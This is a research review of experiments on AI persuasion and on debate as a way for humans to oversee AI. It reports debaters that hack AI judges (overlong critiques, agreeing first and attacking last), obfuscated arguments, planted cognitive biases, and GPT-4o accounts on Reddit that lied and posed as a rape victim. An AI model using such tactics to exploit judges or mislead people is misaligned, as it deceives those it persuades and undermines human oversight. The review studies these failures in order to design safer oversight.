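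Wen and colleagues recorded wrong verdicts on such questions, and the models reached their methods without instructions. Unplanned discovery has therefore been shown for hurried raters and a reward that did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is only plausible for careful raters and a well-built reward. The more serious kind may also be hard to detect. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model but did hardly better than chance on theirs.

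The most informative next experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show new raters the corrected reading model's wrong answers from before and after training, give them enough time to read the whole passage, and see whether they accept more of the later answers.

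## AI persuasion in experiments and in the world

The models in those training experiments became more convincing as a side effect. Other researchers have told language models to change people's minds and measured how much their views changed. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared such models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners.

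### Contests with human experts

In the first three experiments, a listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The listener chatted with either a person or one of several leading AI models, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders shifted ratings by about 13 points more than the control chats did, and no group of human persuaders shifted them nearly as much.

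| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 plus a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

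No individual debater clearly beat the AI average. Debaters held only 18 conversations each on average, so there is little data on any one of them, but just 3 of 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI average. If every debater had matched the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

These were opinions, so a listener who moved from 40 to 53 had not necessarily made a mistake. Quiz questions are a better test of error. Language models' arguments for wrong answers lower people's scores, and their arguments for right answers raise them.

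In the fourth experiment, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for that charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6, which makes the AI roughly three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from a real donation.

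In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments and found that most of the effect had faded. The AI's effect on these listeners had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading doesn't help a judge who has to give a verdict right after hearing an argument.

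### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by inviting 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by about 1 point, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

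Slowing the AI and shortening its messages made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

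The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far they shifted listeners. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Listeners also rated the slowed AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. The drop was only about half as large for making them feel understood.

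An earlier experiment fits this account. According to UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. Its other advantages were that it gave more practical detail, such as which vegan brands to buy, and was more agreeable.

The 55-word limit made the AI much less persuasive, which suggests that it had relied on the quantity of information it gave rather than on short phrases that act as a hidden psychological trigger. But the researchers had told the models to argue from information, because earlier work had found this most effective, so their success would naturally come from facts. The limit also made messages both shorter and slower, so the drop could reflect fewer claims or the extra time listeners had to think of objections.

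### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader study, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence produced the largest shift, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's experiences, did worse than the plain instruction.

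Telling the model about the listener added less than half a point on average. This is surprising given the worry that AI could fit arguments to one person's weaknesses, though the models had only a short profile of each listener. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Differences in later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

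The same project included a search that might have uncovered an unknown weakness. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations as a surrogate for human listeners, predicting how much a reply would shift their opinions. In live conversations with people, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models and made the smaller one as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the gain was 0.6 points. The gains were larger where the chosen replies contained more factual claims, so the search seems to have favored a tactic that already worked rather than found a new weakness.

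The search was small, though, and could easily have missed a rare exploit. The researchers used the reward model to choose among a dozen or so replies that all followed the same instruction, and they expect that choosing between different strategies would have worked better.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Using an automated checker that agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers, the team rated 81 percent of 466,769 claims as accurate. When they asked the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction shifts opinions by 15.9 points. It made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one claim,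 were inaccurate.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarizes this as a trade-off in which the most persuasive arguments tend to be the least accurate. But when the team told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive, so the experiments don't support the conclusion that lies persuade better than facts. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

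### Is a flood of claims an exploit?

A person who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds to read, check and answer each one. Nobody can check claims that fast, so it matters whether overwhelming someone this way counts as an exploit.

One reason to say yes is that the method works for either side. The models argued for whatever position the researchers assigned and apparently never ran out of supporting facts, so a long list of such facts is weak evidence for a position. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

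Persuading people with evidence is arguably not an exploit, because evidence should change minds, and more evidence should change them more. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent. The AI's knowledge and typing speed don't seem enough to make this an exploit. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

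The answer depends on why making more claims persuades people, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't settle that. Each claim might add a little weight, which is how evidence should work, at least if the claims are true and fairly chosen. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener. Or listeners might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong without weighing any of them, which would be an exploit.

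An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some listeners the same 37 claims, along with a day and an internet connection to check them. If the true claims still persuaded listeners and the false ones didn't, the listeners would mainly have been responding to evidence. If both kinds still persuaded them, checking would be a weaker protection than most plans for supervising AI assume. For now, it is fair to call a flood of claims an exploit when the listener has no time to check them, but unfair to call information in general an exploit.

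### Arguing back less

People can resist a large number of claims by arguing back, but they may not do so when they think the speaker is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued against their initial view. Some believed it was another participant, and others knew it was an AI.

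People who knew they were talking to an AI system argued less and ended up more persuaded. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying with an AI system, because they think its position is fixed. Arguing would have made them come up with reasons for their own view, which would have strengthened it.

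Three variations support that explanation. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that the AI could be persuaded, and when they had the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when they received a message they couldn't answer.

The effect may not extend to beliefs that people care about more. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person. Reduced arguing also can't easily explain the results of the contests with debaters, because nobody told listeners in those contests that they were talking to an AI.

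The variations suggest an easy precaution, which is to make trying to change an AI adviser's mind part of its supervisor's job. This might backfire if the adviser never concedes. MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's answer to a business case, and the model defended its answer more strongly the harder they pushed.

### Outside the experiments

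Anyone can now rent a system that out-persuades champion debaters, yet there is little sign of its effects in public life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for them in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least \$187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that, but they lost badly and did worse in key races than polls had predicted. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, which covered five operations. None of them attracted much attention from real audiences.

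The election result is weak evidence because advertisements differ from conversations, the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls miss for many reasons. A campaign that had chatbots text voters provides more informative evidence. Only 1.7 percent of the voters replied, and between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than the conversations in the experiments. That is about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters contacted.

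Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a distinction from political science that makes sense of this. A message has to reach people before they can accept it, so roughly

$$\text{average shift} = P(\text{receive}) \times \text{shift among those who receive it}.$$

If every voter who replied had moved by 13 points, as listeners did in the experiments, the average over everyone the campaign contacted would still be only $0.017 \times 13 \approx 0.2$ points. Chatbots write arguments almost for free, but most of the cost is in reaching people, so they save less money than that would suggest. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost \$48 to \$75 per persuaded voter, compared with \$100 for ordinary campaigning.

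Tadepalli adds that paid volunteers give the AI their full attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. They may also trust it more than they would elsewhere. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* similarly says that people in the experiments by Chen and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study and may have thought it neutral for that reason.

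Linch considers the same conflict and gives more weight to real-world evidence than to experiments. He guesses that current systems fall somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include everything from diplomacy to building relationships. This is compatible with AI winning 14-minute text conversations, since these are a small part of what a diplomat or salesperson does.

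Linch also reports evidence to the contrary. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98 percent of human users. In OpenAI's test, contractors had rated the same model's arguments at about the 78th percentile. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a victim of rape. The experiment was widely condemned, but someone using AI to deceive people would not follow research ethics either, so laboratory studies may understate what the models can do, although the people on this forum had asked for arguments.

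The lack of reach may also be temporary. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI system could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, shaping nearly everything they saw in a way they could not avoid. Repeated contact might then make up for the fading effect of each conversation. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) provides some evidence against this, reporting that people tended to stay anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to AI-generated arguments.

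None of the reasons that depend on reach protect a judge. Voters can delete a text message, but a judge has to read what the debaters write, so laboratory experiments are a better guide than elections to whether the argument will reach the judge. They are a worse guide to how strongly the judge will resist it, because the listeners in these experiments lost nothing by being wrong and mostly heard one side, whereas a judge can earn more for correct verdicts and also hears from an opponent.

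## Debates before human judges

Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, the debater with the right answer usually wins, so training both debaters to win also teaches them to answer honestly.

A debater who exploits a weakness in the judge can win even if the opponent refutes every lie, because something else may have persuaded the judge. An opponent can answer an invented quotation by producing the real text, but a confident tone or an impressive technical term contains nothing to disprove. The opponent has to notice what is swaying the judge and explain it in terms the judge can follow, and even then the judge may not change the verdict. In the worst case, an argument could make the judge stop taking the other side seriously, and no reply would help.

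Exposing exploits some of the time may not deter a liar. Suppose a debater with the wrong answer wins 10 percent of the time with plain arguments, 60 percent with an exploit that nobody exposes, and never when the opponent exposes it. If $x$ is the chance of exposure, the exploit pays whenever

$$0.6\,(1 - x) > 0.1 ,$$

so the opponent has to expose it more than five times out of six. A debater with the right answer has more to lose. If it wins 90 percent of the time with plain arguments, 95 percent with an unexposed exploit and 40 percent after exposure, the exploit pays only when the chance of exposure is below 9 percent. With numbers like these, training would teach debaters to use exploits mainly when they are wrong.

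### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which people debated physics questions, such as ones about icebergs or a ball on a string, before judges who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, even though neither could find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

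Their method is easiest to explain using logic. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that is about 50 percent likely to be true, and asserts both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Because $F$ is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the second if $A$ is true, and the first if $A$ is false. The debater then supports each assertion with two more in the same way. Each round doubles the number of steps, so after seven rounds there are 128, of which only one is false.

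Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge has time to check five chosen at random. The judge finds the flaw only 5 percent of the time, so finding no flaw is almost no evidence that the argument is sound. A judge who initially put the chance of a flaw at 50 percent would still put it at $0.95/(1 + 0.95)$, or about 49 percent.

The opponent can only say that there is an error somewhere in the argument, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, correct argument. An expert may find the argument suspicious because nobody experienced would approach the problem that way. But according to a reply under the post, this suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it to the judge.

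Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how well the mistakes were hidden.

### A repair, and what it assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it rates as too high or too low, and splits that claim. This continues until the question is small enough for a person to answer. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error.

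Against the 100-step argument, the estimator can say that each step is 99 percent likely to be true but that exactly one is false. The argument as a whole then fails, even though nobody has located the mistake. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so the step it picks is almost certainly true, and the estimator was off by only 1 percentage point. (In practice the prover would have to split its argument a few pieces at a time, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of pieces.)

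The cost is that a correct argument with 100 essential steps can lose in the same way. An honest prover therefore needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then stability with constant $\rho$ means that

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

For a chain of 100 steps that must all be true, $\rho$ is 100, so a 1 percent chance of error in each step can overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, $\rho$ is only 4. If a true answer has no stable argument, the method rejects it, but a dishonest prover still gains no advantage.

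The proof also assumes that an honest prover can correctly answer every question it splits the problem into, and that training finds the strategies the proof describes. The July 2026 revision fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability.

In an early trial, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with about a billion parameters to play both roles in debates about long passages. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. This is a weak test of the theory, because models this small may be unable to play well under any rules.

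*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile or picks one of its claims to challenge. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when most don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then be misdescribed, so an opponent who challenges one at random has about a 26 percent chance of picking a false one. If the debater had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single error could overturn the majority, and the opponent would win by pointing out this fragility. The method's guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas earlier guarantees held only on average over many questions.

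Neither proof covers exploits, because both define the judge's final answer as correct. A debater that knew the judge's weaknesses could steer the debate towards them. Suppose the debate could end in any of 1,000 small questions, and the judge would get 10 of them wrong. If the final question were random, the judge would err 1 percent of the time, but a debater that could choose the question would pick one of those 10. The opposing debater could learn to predict the judge's mistakes, but training would then reward it for agreeing with those mistakes.

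The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on the same assumption, that the human input is good. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use. This one proposes training a model through debate until it answers honestly. The training must be thorough enough that neither debater could gain much by trying a new strategy. But if the judge can be exploited, thorough training is also the most likely way for a debater to discover how.

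### Planting biases in a debate

In autumn 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested human judges directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They planted known persuasive tricks in one side's speeches and showed the debates to 369 people. The debates were about four short detective stories, which the judges had not read. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers blamed most. The judges read six speeches, in which each side retold the events, made its case and rebutted the other's. Debaters could choose which facts to stress but could not invent any. Judges received \$4.50, plus 50 cents if they picked the real culprit.

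The researchers tested four tricks: padding a speech with unnecessary detail, using professional jargon, using logical fallacies, and repeatedly returning to one early fact as the standard for everything else. They applied each trick to the side with the right answer in half of the manipulated debates and to the side with the wrong answer in the other half. They ran a small search using six AI judges as surrogate models, and kept a version only if it moved at least one judge towards the manipulated side and none away.

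Judges sided with the manipulated debater in 174 of 297 debates, or 59 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7 to 11 points, but each trick had too few judges for its estimate to be significant on its own.

Few judges recognized the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, compared with 49 percent of those who had read an unaltered one. Only 30 percent correctly named the manipulated side, and 11 percent identified the trick. Judges who were familiar with a bias were no less susceptible to it.

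The judges who correctly named the biased side had voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. This may mean that noticing a trick helps people resist it. But judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have voted against it. The judges who named the biased side were also no better than the others at finding the culprit.

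Judges who looked for contradictions did better. All nine who explained their verdict by pointing to an inconsistency were right. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and only two of those eight sided with the manipulated debater, compared with 63 percent of the other judges who gave reasons. This is encouraging, but the group is tiny, and all nine had read the easiest of the four stories.

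Relying on physical evidence made judges more accurate but did not help them resist the tricks. In a story about a stolen necklace, the decisive clue was the marks that high heels had left in a bedroom carpet. The innocent suspect wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who didn't. Across all four stories, however, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater in 31 of 45 cases.

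The experiment leaves out the main defence that debate offers, which is an opponent who can point out tricks. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but kept the other side's text from the original debate. The 8.6 points therefore measure how far these tricks move a judge when the opponent doesn't respond to them.

The judges also had little evidence to work with. In the 72 untouched debates, 37 people picked the real culprit, about the number expected from random guessing. A small influence can easily change such verdicts, but a judge with strong evidence for one side might be harder to sway.

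Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the gap could just as well be due to two of the stories being easier than the others.

### Debates that helped

Debate made people more accurate in an experiment where both sides could answer each other. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well. About half the participants started with a false general belief that could lead to more specific errors. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the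 1970s dealt only with research into them.

Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds in turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants took part in a consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and answered their questions.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
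|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.028$), and it probably overstates the benefit. The other groups had a similar mix of beliefs and started near 50 percent, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The first group's low start was therefore probably partly bad luck, and its score would have tended to rise anyway. The better evidence is that all four groups who read debates improved, by 4 to 16 points, while the group with a single adviser did not.

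Discussion after a debate barely improved accuracy, but combining separate verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Verdicts given with at least 75 percent confidence were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all verdicts. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to follow the manipulated side. Confidence may be a useful guide to accuracy only when nobody is trying to exploit the judge.

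Even after reading a debate, judges were wrong about 40 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements and did not have experts check them. The debaters argued fixed positions and had no information about the judge's beliefs, so the results apply to ordinary arguments rather than ones tailored to one person.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, compared human judges whose prior beliefs were mainstream or sceptical. Debate again led to better judgments than a single adviser did. Carro and colleagues note that the gains for these judges were smaller than those in their own study, though the judges had also started out more accurate.

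Several earlier experiments tested reading comprehension with a story that the debaters could see and the judge could not. In 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions. A year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue at greater length, and judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time. Khan and colleagues then replaced the human debaters with language models, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges under every set of rules.

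These tests suit debate unusually well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains that debate can beat consultancy on them by bringing out evidence from a passage the judge can't see. Results have been more mixed on problems where the judge has all the facts but needs help following the reasoning.

### Errors that survive training

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so researchers train debaters with AI judges instead. The results show which errors a debater can still exploit when an opponent is training against it, but not how people would respond.

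In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the solver trained alone, the judge accepted more and more wrong solutions. The researchers then added a critic, whose reward depended on convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent.

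In early runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer replies until it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes a different trick, in which the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh, emotive language. When the rules gave the critic two turns, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's answers kept improving, apparently because a good solution was still its best chance of winning.

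In both experiments, the critic exploited the judge it was meant to protect. Adding an opponent therefore also adds a second system with an incentive to find the judge's weaknesses.

Longer debates may protect against arguments that exploit a judge's errors. In tests described in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, selecting arguments for their effect on an AI judge could produce such arguments, but further rounds of debate reduced the problem. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

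Panels of judges can fail too. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one AI model discuss a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it only 18 percent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

### The missing experiment

Experiments have tested debate before human judges, but none has yet used a debater that is much more capable than the judges and has trained at length against them.

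| Experiment | Judges | Tuning against the judge | Opponent's chance to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | People | Planted tricks, screened on six AI models | None, because its speeches stayed the same |
| Carro and colleagues | People | None | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | People and AI models | Best of 16 drafts, chosen by a model | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | A weaker AI model | Many steps of training | Only in versions with a rebuttal |

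The gap in ability was also modest in the training experiments. Kenton and colleagues' solver started slightly below the judge's level in mathematics and then overtook it. In the human experiments, the debaters knew more than the judges about the question, but they had not been taught what mistakes this kind of judge makes.

The outcome of the missing experiment is hard to predict, because more capable debaters should be better at both inventing tricks and exposing them. In the earlier selection calculation, equal search on both sides helps the truth unless false arguments offer more ways to exploit the judge. AI systems that already out-persuade champion debaters could supply much of the skill, but training them with human judges would take a very large number of verdicts. A developer would therefore probably train a surrogate judge on a smaller number, and the debaters would learn to exploit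 the surrogate's errors, including any that people share.

Researchers could run a smaller version now by training debaters against a surrogate for human judges and showing the resulting debates to new people. Some would read debates in which the opponent had received equal training, and others would read the same arguments with the opponent's original speeches, as in the detective debates. The difference between the two groups would show how much protection an opponent provides.

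### Which exploits a designer could find beforehand

The easiest exploits to foresee are the ones psychologists have already named. A designer can include them in a debate, as Liu and colleagues did, and measure how much they sway people. Many have simple remedies. Word limits stop a debater from winning by length, and simultaneous turns prevent either side from having the last word. The designer can also vary which side different judges see first in each debate.

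Barnes and Christiano found other tricks by having people play the game and try to cheat, and they changed the rules after each one. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state explicit claims. When debaters used vague words and decided later what they had meant, the researchers introduced cross-examination. An opponent can question a copy of an AI debater that was saved before the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. People can't be copied, so in debates between people, a teammate who had seen only the exchange up to the disputed statement could answer instead. The researchers found the obfuscated argument in the same way, but it was the one problem they could not fix with a new rule.

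Training against an AI judge can reveal tricks that nobody thought to try, such as agreeing first and attacking last. The team that found this trick expects it to appear with other models too, because the rules let the critic speak last and give it nothing to gain from honesty. Designers can find such flaws in the rules without involving people. But a trick that exploits a particular weakness of human judgment will appear only if the AI judge shares that weakness.

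A designer can also detect an exploit without understanding it, by mixing in questions with known answers and measuring how often the judge is right. Kenton and colleagues could tell that their judge was failing because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. But rare exploits are easy to miss. If an exploit works on one question in 1,000, a test of 300 questions has only a 26 percent chance of including a question where it works. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3,000 questions, each with a human verdict.

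Using different kinds of judges could reveal more errors, but, as with illusions, it would not reveal an error that everyone makes. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical paper in which Voudouris and colleagues suggest that varied juries could make it harder for debaters to exploit systematic errors, but warn that shared biases would remain.

The hardest exploits to find beforehand would work only on questions that nobody can check, such as those about the distant future. A debater might learn that judges accept a certain kind of reasoning on these questions. It would still score well on tests of mathematics and reading comprehension, and the designers might find the reasoning convincing themselves.
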